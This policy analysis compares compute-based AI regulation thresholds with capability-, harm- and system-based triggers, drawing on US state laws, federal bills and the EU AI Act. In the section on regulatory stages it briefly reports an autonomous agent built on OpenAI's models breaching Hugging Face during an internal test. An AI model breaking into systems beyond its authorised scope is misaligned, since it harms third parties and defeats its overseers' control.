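# Regulating AI by deployed system, demonstrated capability or harm instead of training compute

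## What is regulated now, and what are the alternatives?

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence mostly cover developers whose models took more than a set number of calculations to train. The European Union set such a threshold in its AI Act, and California, New York and Illinois have since set theirs ten times higher. Policymakers use the number of calculations as a proxy for some mix of greater capability, greater risk of misuse and greater downstream harm, as Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) explain in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

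Critics dispute how good a proxy training compute is, and they have proposed alternatives. Lawmakers could attach duties to the finished product instead of the trained network inside it. They could impose duties when tests show that an AI has a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks. Or they could base duties on harm, either harm that a company should have foreseen or harm that has already happened. These proposals address different questions about a rule, so they are not quite the rivals they are often taken to be.

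### Models and systems

A phone assistant that answers email is built around a *model*, a trained network made up of a very large set of numbers that turns incoming text into outgoing text. The model cannot open an inbox or send anything on its own. Someone has to add a tool that fetches messages, written instructions about tone, a filter that blocks certain replies, and permission to send from the owner's account. The model and these additions together form a *system*. If a security firm connects the same model to a network scanner and lets it work unattended for a week, what the model can do changes a great deal, even though its numbers stay the same. Engineers call the software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and retry failed attempts *scaffolding*.

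The distinction also applies to companies. A *developer* trains the model, an *integrator* builds a system from it, and a *deployer* puts the system to use. For the email assistant, these might be three firms or one.

Legislators have not carefully distinguished "model" from "system". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines an "artificial intelligence model" as "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the 2026 amendment to the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, uses the same wording. A federal discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), defines a model much more narrowly, as the set of weights, the numerical values that training produces. The email assistant's filter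 and permissions are clearly outside the model under the federal wording. A lawyer could argue that they are part of it under the California wording, though probably without much success, because the rest of the statute depends on how much computing went into training.

### Trigger, duty and stage

A rule of this kind must specify a *trigger*, a *duty* and a *stage*. The trigger is the fact that brings a company, model or system under the rule. The duty is what the rule then requires. The stage is the point in a model's life when the duty must be met: during training, before release, during use inside the company, or after something has gone wrong.

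Under SB 53, a developer becomes a "frontier developer" once it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, so coverage can begin before the model is finished. If the developer and its affiliates also had over $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has additional obligations.

The duties apply at different times. A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must review it at least once a year. Every frontier developer must publish a short report before or when it releases a new frontier model, giving the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. When a large developer uses a model inside the company (*internal deployment*),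 it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the resulting catastrophic risk every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Four invented companies illustrate the effect. A start-up with $40 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations must provide the short report and the incident reports. A firm with $600 million in revenue and an identical model must also provide the framework, the assessment summaries and the regular filings on internal use. Another firm with $600 million in revenue that stops training at 9 × 10^25 operations doesn't have to provide any of these, however well its model performs. The same is true of an integrator that builds a product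 on another company's frontier model and has never trained one.

The stage at which a rule applies can matter as much as what triggers it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a federal bill, H.R. 9917, that would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and incidents outside structured testing. The breach began in an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill would probably not have covered the incident that prompted it.

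### Training compute

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication on numbers with a decimal point. (Computer makers use nearly the same abbreviation, FLOPS, for operations per second. That is a speed. The legal thresholds are totals.)

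The European threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and the American one is ten times higher, at 10^26. A data center with 10,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would reach the European threshold in just under 12 days and the American one in about 116 days.

Under SB 53, a developer adds up the operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification that it makes. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has therefore crossed the threshold. The operations a model later uses to answer questions or work through a task do not count.

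The 10^26-operation threshold in American law goes back at least to President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which the federal government has since rescinded. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, used a training cost of $100 million, according to Bommasani and colleagues. An early version of New York's RAISE Act applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final text adopted the definition in California law and dropped the dollar test.

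### The rules in December 2026

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). New York's governor approved the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition of an amendment, which became law in March 2026 and brought the state into line with California (IAPP, *The new frontier*). The act applies from January 1, 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, the only American law to require an independent third party to audit developers' safety practices (Dunne, *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, 2026).

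In Congress, Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found the draft's main definitions largely the same as those in the state laws. In July the two members introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026).

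| Rule or proposal | Trigger | Companies covered | Status, December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | By default, training compute of 10^25 FLOP; the regulator may weigh other measures | Developers of such models, whatever their revenue | In force | Bommasani and colleagues |
| California SB 53 | Training compute above 10^26 operations | All frontier developers; more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 1, 2026 | California Legislature; Center Forward |
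| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same two groups, for models with some development, deployment or operation in New York | Law; takes effect January 1, 2027 | New York State Senate |
| Illinois SB 315 | Training compute above 10^26 operations | Frontier developers; more duties, including the audit, for large ones | Governor signed it on July 6, 2026 | Future of Privacy Forum; Dunne |
| Great American AI Act | Training compute above 10^26 operations, plus over $50 million in annual revenue | Developers that meet both tests; more duties above $500 million | Discussion draft; the FRONTIER Act grew out of it | U.S. House of Representatives |
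| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July text | Training compute above 10^26 operations | All frontier developers; more duties in two higher tiers set by revenue and AI spending | In House committees since July 23, 2026; a sponsor is rewriting it | U.S. House of Representatives; Broadband Breakfast |

The rules share a compute threshold but differ more in how they sort the companies above it. California uses one year's revenue. The FRONTIER Act looks back over 36 months and considers AI-related development spending as well as revenue. It defines a "large" developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending, and a "very large" developer as one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

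These tests can classify the same firm differently. A laboratory that spends $3 billion on development and earns $100 million would be large under the federal bill but not under California's law. The reverse is true of a software company with $600 million in revenue that spent $300 million on a frontier model. The federal test seems better at identifying the firms advancing the technology, but someone has to decide which spending counts as AI-related.

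The July text of the FRONTIER Act would place the heaviest duty on its top tier, very large developers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, they would have to retain a federally licensed verification organization that could access their unredacted records at any time. Large developers would need an annual independent audit, and all frontier developers would have to produce transparency and incident reports.

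That text will be revised. Trahan released an outline on November 19 that would let state laws stricter than the bill stand, whereas the July version would have barred states from imposing new obligations of the same kind. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that she had not released the full wording. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. A new Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses convenes in January, and the bill will lapse if it has not passed by then. For now, the binding American rules on frontier models are state laws.

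### Four kinds of threshold

After his veto of SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics for a better basis for policy. Their California Report, published in June 2025, sorts possible thresholds by what they measure:

- properties of the developer, such as its headcount or revenue;
- the cost of the model, which includes training compute as well as dollars;
- properties of the model, such as its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities;
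- impact, such as the number of commercial users.

None of these approaches is unique to AI. Bommasani and colleagues cite the American limit on lead in children's products, which a laboratory checks by measuring the lead, as a rule based on a property of the product. Their example of a rule based on impact is the EU's Digital Services Act, which puts heavier duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

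They advise starting with the purpose of the rule. A legislature that wants to shield start-ups can exempt firms by headcount or revenue. If the worry is that criminals will misuse a particular ability, the natural measure is test results for that ability. If the worry is large-scale disruption to society, the natural measure is impact.

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can test a model only once it exists and can measure its impact only after release. A duty to handle training data well therefore cannot sensibly depend on the number of users, because training is over by the time anyone can count them. Verification is also a problem, since outsiders can rerun a test of a model but may need access to the data center's records to check compute. Bommasani and colleagues note that an earlier AI rule in New York let companies decide whether it covered them,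 and many concluded that it did not.

They oppose generic thresholds based on the developer, because some of the most important AI companies have few employees and because such thresholds would cover giant firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. They think compute should not be used alone and works best as an inexpensive first filter. They find test results and impact promising but not yet practical.

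A *capability trigger*, one of the three alternatives, depends on what a model or system has been shown to do. In this scheme it belongs with the properties of the model, although testers often examine a model with scaffolding around it, and the result then reflects the system as much as the model.

A *harm-based trigger* differs from an impact-based one, such as a count of users, which measures how many people a product could affect rather than whether it hurt anyone. An obscure model with a few hundred users could still do serious damage. Bommasani and colleagues cover actual harm separately, in a chapter on reporting accidents and other adverse events.

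A *system-level duty* applies to the system as deployed. It falls outside the scheme because it is a duty, not a threshold, and a legislature could attach it to any of the four thresholds. For example, the legislature could require filters and activity logs in every system built on a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or only in systems that employers use for hiring. Moving from models to systems therefore does not by itself determine which companies are covered, and anyone who wants to drop the compute threshold still has to choose another trigger.

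### Laws that mix them

Existing laws already combine these elements. SB 53 covers developers based on training compute and places more duties on those with higher revenue. It also uses harm to define the catastrophic risks these companies must manage, which are broadly foreseeable risks that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law does not require a covered developer to assess whether its model makes unfair loan decisions, because that is not a catastrophic risk under this definition.

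The duty also includes a capability trigger. A large frontier developer must describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and how it applies safeguards based on the results. California law therefore already uses the idea of duties that start with a demonstrated capability, but it leaves the hardest decision, where to set the thresholds, to the developer.

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee presented SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the California Report's recommendations, but the bill only partly follows them on what triggers regulation. Bommasani and colleagues wanted compute as a first filter to identify developers who might deserve a closer look. SB 53 uses that filter but follows it with a revenue test, which doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. The closer look happens afterwards, within the company's own framework.

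The FRONTIER Act combines more criteria. It uses compute to set its outer boundary and money to set its tiers. It also has a harm-based trigger: on a finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model, a far more drastic measure than requiring a report. The Act also takes some account of the deployed system, because a new feature can count as a "substantial modification" of the model if it makes a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk necessary.

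But all of these extra elements apply only to models above the compute threshold. Under the July text, the responsible official could raise the 10^26 figure by regulation but could not lower it. If a developer found a way to build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the compute, covering it would take a new act of Congress. The EU gave its regulator more discretion. Its 10^25 figure is a presumption that a company can try to rebut. Under Annex XIII of the AI Act, the regulator can also consider a model's size, test results or reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the regulator to a risky model below the threshold.

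California's lawmakers acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

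## Why do critics reject training compute as the trigger?

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to put safeguards in place against catastrophic harm, on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he described a choice between a threshold based on the cost and number of computations and an approach in which "we should evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors."

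He made two complaints in his message. He thought smaller, specialized models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", so a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill did not consider "whether an AI system is deployed in high-risk environments", makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. The bill would have covered a very large model that suggests recipes but not a small one that ranks patients for surgery.

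In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued against regulating use. He wrote that a government can either require safe development or let companies build unsafe systems and then tell people what they may do with them. He saw no way to enforce those limits on users, "let alone on the systems themselves". He has a point about catastrophic misuse, since someone planning a cyberattack will not respect a list of permitted uses. His argument is weaker for hospitals and banks, which can lose their licenses if they break the rules.

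SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, also relies on a compute threshold, regardless of where people use the model. The main change was that SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, whereas SB 1047 would have required safeguards.

Researchers were making a more technical case against compute at the same time. In the best-known critique, published in 2024, the computer scientist Sara Hooker called fixed thresholds "shortsighted" and described the relationship between compute and risk as "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). A more recent critique, *The LLM Mirage* (2026), argues that thresholds became popular because compute is convenient to measure, which led officials to define advanced AI by what went into it and pay less attention to its effects in use.

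### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) gave the fullest reply to Hooker in *Training Compute Thresholds*, and they agree with her that compute is a poor measure of risk. More compute usually lowers a model's *loss*, its error in predicting text or other data. Lower loss usually makes the model more capable, and a more capable model can be more dangerous. But each of these relationships is loose, and the danger also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself.

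Supporters of compute thresholds defend them on practical grounds. A company about to spend millions of dollars on a training run estimates beforehand how many operations it will take, so a regulator can require strong security while training is still under way. After the run, the total can be calculated from the model's specifications or hardware records. The firm that rents out the chips can confirm it without seeing the model's design or data. A developer that uses less compute with the same methods gets a worse model, which discourages evading the threshold.

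Training runs that use more compute also cost more. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, assuming an optimistic rental price of $1.80 per chip per hour. That cost kept the rule from applying to academics and most start-ups, at least in 2024.

These advantages make compute suitable as what they call an "initial filter". They argue that a crude measure should trigger only cheap, provisional duties, such as notifying the government, testing the model and assessing its risks. The test results should then determine which safeguards the developer must keep. A regulator could require some precautions from the start, but should let the developer drop them if the model turns out to be harmless. Similarly, in the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological risk assessments, a full assessment follows only if a contaminant's concentration passes a set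 level.

Heim and Koessler also think most AI rules should not depend on compute. They would address hiring discrimination through rules on the application, and copyright through rules on all general-purpose models, as the EU's AI Act does. This largely answers Newsom's complaint about use. The patient-ranking model needs its own law, but the lack of one is no reason to stop screening very large models for dangerous abilities.

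A month after the veto, the newsletter Transformer made the economic case for compute thresholds in *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*. It argued that without a threshold to filter models, every new model would need expensive tests for dangerous abilities, which many start-ups could not afford, though the largest companies could. This argument depends on a prediction that dangerous new abilities will probably appear first in the models with the largest training runs. If that is wrong, the threshold selects the wrong models for testing, even if it is cheap to apply.

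### Cheaper training

Researchers keep finding better model designs and training methods, so reaching a given level of ability takes fewer operations each year. If that number halved annually, training a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, and a fixed American threshold would no longer cover it.

Heim and Koessler accept this but argue that it isn't evasion, because everyone's methods improve together. Another point in their favor is that the companies with the most chips benefit from the same improvements and can use them to build even stronger models. A fixed threshold would then cover the first model with a dangerous ability but miss later models that reach it with less compute. That is a serious failing if the law is meant to control everyone who has the ability, and a smaller one if it is meant to give early warning.

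Regulators could lower the threshold as methods improve, but that would bring in more and more small developers. They could instead count *effective compute*, which adjusts for better methods. If a developer's methods are four times as efficient as those behind a reference model, a run of 2.5 × 10^25 operations counts as 10^26. But someone has to choose the performance test used to measure efficiency, and can apply it only to a finished model. Heim and Koessler recommend that companies use effective compute internally and that regulators not use it for now.

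*Distillation* makes the problem worse. A developer trains a smaller model on answers or examples produced by a larger one. The smaller model picks up much of the larger one's ability with far less compute, and the law may never count the operations that trained the larger one.

*Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that the best openly available models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models on several measures. Epoch AI expects abilities that appear at the frontier to be widely available, without restrictions, within a year. Distillation is only one of the improvements behind these figures, and general benchmarks are an uncertain guide to specific abilities such as skill with pathogens. Still, the gap suggests how much time a regulator gains by testing the large model first.

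A training compute threshold gains little more than time. A distilled model needs a stronger one to learn from, and if the stronger model passed the threshold, its developer already had duties. But those duties don't extend to a small model that another company trains to have the same ability.

### Computation after training

A developer or user can also make a model more capable after training by letting it reason for longer or try again. Engineers call computation at this stage *inference*. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 50 chance of finding a working way into a computer, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Retrying works well when software can check the result automatically, as it can with a break-in, but helps much less with a legal opinion, which someone has to read.

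*Beyond Training* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an ability that takes 10^26 training operations when a model answers in one pass might take only 10^24 with repeated attempts, longer reasoning or several models working together. The paper also reviewed existing threshold regimes and found that none ties a duty to inference.

The gains from extra inference have limits. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), performance often reaches a plateau, and a model of GPT-4's ability probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times the usual inference. On one set of puzzles, though, performance kept improving over a 10,000-fold increase. Cost is also a limit, because training is a one-time expense while inference costs money on every use. A company serving millions of people can rarely afford thousands of attempts per question, but the expense may be worthwhile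 for an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

Transformer suggested counting inference compute toward the threshold. But one customer may run a model for a second and another for a week, so the developer cannot know the total in advance. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* raises the option of adding a second, lower threshold alongside the 10^26 one.

Scaffolding raises ability in a similar way. An integrator might have one model plan an intrusion, a second carry out the steps and a third check the results. If each took 8 × 10^25 operations to train, none would cross the American threshold, although the total would be 2.4 × 10^26. Heim and Koessler cite estimates from 2023 that improvements made after the main training run can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. At that rate, a model trained with 10^25 operations could perform like one trained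 with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

Some defenders of compute thresholds would allow for improvements made after pre-training by basing the threshold on the finished product (ChatGPT, say, instead of its underlying model) and perhaps adding a tenfold safety margin. They did not expect such improvements to let a model match one pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute. But a margin helps only if officials guess correctly how much future techniques will add.

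Inference and scaffolding rule out training compute as a measure of what a system can do, and they also weaken it somewhat as a filter. The developer of a model above the threshold is covered and can test it with tools and long running times, but if all the underlying models are below the threshold, nobody is covered, whatever an integrator builds from them. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, sees the same weakness in the wording of the EU AI Act, whose strictest general-purpose rules apply to "models", while "systems" and "agents" may be replacing models as significant sources of risk.

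### The case of GPT-5

The filter relies on the prediction that the most capable models will have the largest training runs. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, seems to be an exception. It outperformed its predecessor, GPT-4.5, on many useful tasks such as coding and search, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that it had probably used less training compute, which had not happened with any earlier GPT model.

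Until recently, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for *pre-training*, the long first run on a huge body of text, as for *post-training*, which refines the result. Around September 2024, they found a way to get much more from post-training by teaching models to reason through problems before answering. Epoch estimates that these methods cut the pre-training needed for the same performance about tenfold. In its example, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training match what used to take $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. Epoch calls the tenfold estimate rough because it comes from limited data and varies with the test.

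OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks it used a smaller one because the larger one would have needed more time and experiments, and OpenAI faced pressure from rivals. The estimate covers only the final training run. If experiments are included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 did.

GPT-5 would have escaped the kind of filter that the newsletter Transformer had sketched ten months earlier, with a threshold above GPT-4's compute and below what people expected for GPT-5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* put that expectation at about 10^27 operations for pre-training, based on the old trend. A threshold of half that would very probably have missed GPT-5. The largest training run known to Epoch AI as of July 2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, and Epoch believes GPT-4.5 took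 slightly less compute to train.

GPT-5 was not an exception. Epoch found that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4, while the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fivefold a year. A common estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10^25 operations, and three times that is well above the European threshold but well below the American one.

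This supports Hooker's claim that the relationship was changing rapidly. Heim and Koessler expected any change to be gradual, but the first reasoning models came out within about two months of the July 2024 data in their paper. Epoch AI (2026) reports that the best score on its index of model capabilities has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this kind of training. Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training also looks outdated. They gave it because the later stages usually took about 1% as much compute, and 14% in the largest case they knew of among general-purpose models. California's law counts the later stages, which seems to have been the right choice.

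Hooker's stronger claim, that thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk, remains unproven. Epoch expected GPT-5 to be an exception to the trend toward larger training runs. It estimated that developers could increase post-training compute about tenfold every four months, but not for much more than a year before post-training took up most of the compute budget. After that, better models would again need larger runs. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put the leading models at roughly 10^27 operations in late 2026. That would fit Epoch's forecast, although Sacks was arguing that a proposed threshold was too low, and his figure is twice the largest run Epoch could confirm.

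On this evidence, a compute threshold still works as a filter if lawmakers set it well below the largest training runs, but becomes unreliable if they set it close to them. A way to cover capable models below the threshold would help. Transformer notes that versions of SB 1047 also covered models with abilities similar to those above the threshold, which it called "a bit of a fudge". The EU lets its regulator designate a model that falls below the threshold. The laws of California, New York and Illinois have no equivalent.

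### Too many models

Other critics worry instead that a fixed threshold will soon cover too many models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data to pass 10^26 operations. Extrapolating from past trends, it projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Those projections fall to about 10 and 61 if investment stalls, and rise to about 80 and 528 if it booms.

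Epoch included only "notable" models, such as those that are highly cited or widely used, and counted all versions from one training run as a single model. A law that counted each modified version separately would cover more models. Either way, the law would cover fewer companies than models, because a leading developer can train several. The projections, from May 2025, depend heavily on spending. The middle one assumes that by 2030 someone will have built a $200 billion computing cluster for a single training run.

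A bill circulating in Congress, which Sacks says Anthropic wrote, has a training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. Sacks wrote in October 2026 that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). At the end of November he said the threshold was about 100 times too low to single out the leading models and warned that it could favor the best-funded laboratories (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

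Sacks is right that a fixed compute threshold will cover more companies over time, though "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration because many AI companies build on other firms' models and never do a large training run. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024, and the computing power that a dollar buys has doubled roughly every 2.1 years. If that continues, the same run will cost about $1 million in 2030, which a modest start-up can afford.

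Whether this makes the filter unworkable depends on what developers must do after crossing the threshold. If 235 developers each had to send a regulator a short notice, that would be a nuisance for them and manageable for the regulator. If each had to commission an independent audit, the threshold would impose the kind of burden that Heim and Koessler wanted a filter to prevent. They propose keeping the early duties light.

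Heim and Koessler are less sure whether the compute threshold should rise or fall over time. Better training methods are a reason to lower it, so that it keeps tracking the same level of ability, while cheaper chips and a growing number of developers are reasons to raise it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites pre-training compute as an example of how a proxy can go wrong. It defines frontier AI by performance instead of a fixed amount of compute, covering general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. This standard rises as the best models improve, and it would have included GPT-5. But someone has to test a model to find out whether it qualifies, an expense the compute filter was meant to avoid.

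## How would a trigger based on capability work?

The EU AI Act already has a trigger based on capability, and it uses training compute as a proxy. The Act's heaviest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", a category that depends mainly on what a model can do. No American statute uses capability to decide which developers it covers, but the largest American developers have written capability thresholds for themselves, and since June 2026 an executive order has allowed the National Security Agency (NSA) to set one in secret.

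### The European test

Article 3(64) of the AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The definition does not list dangerous abilities. It is relative, so a model can stop meeting it when more capable models appear.

Article 51 puts a model in the systemic-risk category if technical tools such as benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) show that it has high-impact capabilities. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, can also add a model by deciding that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes high-impact capabilities, and the developer has to argue otherwise.

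Oak and Wren are two invented models. Oak is mediocre and took 2 × 10^25 operations to train. Wren took only 6 × 10^24, because its developer distilled it from a much larger model, but it beats Oak on almost every test.

Article 52 requires Oak's developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. A company that has budgeted for 2 × 10^25 operations learns this early, so the deadline can pass before training ends. The developer can argue in its notification that Oak exceptionally poses no systemic risk. According to Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, the developer must show that Oak is less capable than the most advanced models. Benchmark scores are the natural evidence, but a developer that notifies before training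 ends has none yet and must argue from smaller runs or similar models.

If the Commission accepts the argument, Oak's developer has only the ordinary duties for general-purpose models. If the Commission rejects it, the developer must also evaluate Oak for systemic risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer bears the burden of proof, so an ambiguous result counts against it.

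No presumption applies to Wren. Its developer may still have to notify the Commission, because the duty in Article 52 depends on whether a model has high-impact capabilities, and compute is only one way to establish that. But the Act sets no score at which a model counts as one of the most advanced, so a developer that doesn't notify the Commission can plausibly claim that it wasn't sure its model qualified.

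The likelier route is designation, which the Commission can make on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII lists the factors it should weigh, which include the model's size, amount of training data, test results, reach, autonomy and the tools it can use. The last factor lets the Commission take account of some scaffolding. After Wren is designated, the developer must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must then give new reasons.

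The European rules can thus exempt Oak and cover Wren, which no rule based on compute alone can do. But Oak's developer has to come forward and prove its case, while the Commission has to notice Wren, test it and justify a decision. A small company's distilled model could be in wide use before the Commission decides.

California, New York and Illinois would cover neither model, because both were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Maldonado notes that New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models and that the March 2026 amendments removed that coverage.

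Some critics object to the European definition of systemic risk itself. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) question why large-scale manipulation, discrimination or false output should count as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models. They would assess systemic risk by how widely institutions depend on a model and how failures spread. A mediocre model that screens job applicants for half of Europe's employers could do more damage than an advanced one with few users. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, has published a study that proposes the number of people using a model as an indicator of systemic risk (summarized in CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*).

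Their objection is convincing for discrimination, which needs no special ability. It is less convincing for finding software vulnerabilities, where the leading models probably do pose risks that others don't. Even there, a relative definition is flawed, because if Wren can help someone break into a power company in 2026, it can still do so in 2028, when it is no longer close to the most advanced models.

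### Turning ability into a score

A regulator needs a numerical threshold to apply such a test. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre commissioned six studies from outside experts on how to apply the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, but the studies do not represent the Commission's position.

*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed scoring method. It tests whether a model is general-purpose, a question that comes before whether the model poses systemic risk. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and the framework provides a way to measure both criteria.

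Burden and colleagues started with 14 mental abilities, drawn from psychologists' theories of human intelligence, and kept four: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. They left out abilities such as controlling a body, because a model can do much intellectual work without a body.

The questions come from ADeLe, a collection of 16,108 items from 20 existing benchmarks, according to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026). A language model follows written rubrics to rate how much of each ability a question requires. For example, a puzzle about train timetables might need little searching but a lot of reasoning.

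To test reasoning at level 3, the evaluators take questions that demand level 3 reasoning and discard any that demand a higher level of any other ability. Otherwise a model might fail a reasoning question only because it misread a difficult text. The model's score for reasoning is the level at which it answers half the questions correctly. A model that gets 80% right at level 3, 50% at level 4 and 15% at level 5 scores 4.

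Burden and colleagues want each level to correspond to human performance, so that about one person in 1,000 could answer a level 3 question. Checking level 5 directly would take on the order of 100,000 people, so they suggest testing people on questions of medium difficulty and extrapolating.

The last step is to combine the four scores, either by averaging them or by requiring a pass in, say, three out of four. The framework leaves the pass mark to policymakers, but the study shows what different marks would do to 15 language models, all from 2025 or earlier. A selection:

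| Model | Average score | Passes at 3.5 | Passes at 4.0 | Passes at 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's LLaMA 3.2, about 1 billion weights | 1.61 | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | No | No | No |
| Meta's LLaMA 3.1, 405 billion weights | 3.73 | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 3.90 | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 14 billion weights | 4.13 | Yes | Yes | No |
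| OpenAI's o1 | 5.33 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number passing out of all 15 | | 8 | 4 | 1 |

The type of average made little difference, but raising the pass mark from 3.5 to 4.0 halved the number of models that qualified. GPT-4o fell just short of 4.0, although Burden and colleagues cite it as the kind of model most people would consider general-purpose.

The scores also include a real case like Oak and Wren, in which the distilled model with 14 billion weights outscored a model with 29 times as many. Rules based on size would rank the two the other way round. The Act's Recital 98, for instance, suggests treating models with at least a billion weights as general if their developers trained them on large amounts of data. That would include Meta's smallest model, which scored 1.61.

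A high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, and it is unclear whether the score reflects the model alone or the model with its tools. The framework leaves policymakers to decide which tools a model may use during testing. A model that can search the web and run a calculator may pass a test that it fails without them.

Another study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* deals directly with high-impact capabilities. It combines scores from benchmarks in general knowledge, advanced science, mathematics and coding into one measure, using a statistical method to set the weights. The regulator picks a reference model, and any model that scores as high or higher counts as having high-impact capabilities. If the reference model scored 70, Oak 52 and Wren 74, Wren would qualify and Oak would not. The regulator could raise the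 bar by choosing a stronger reference model.

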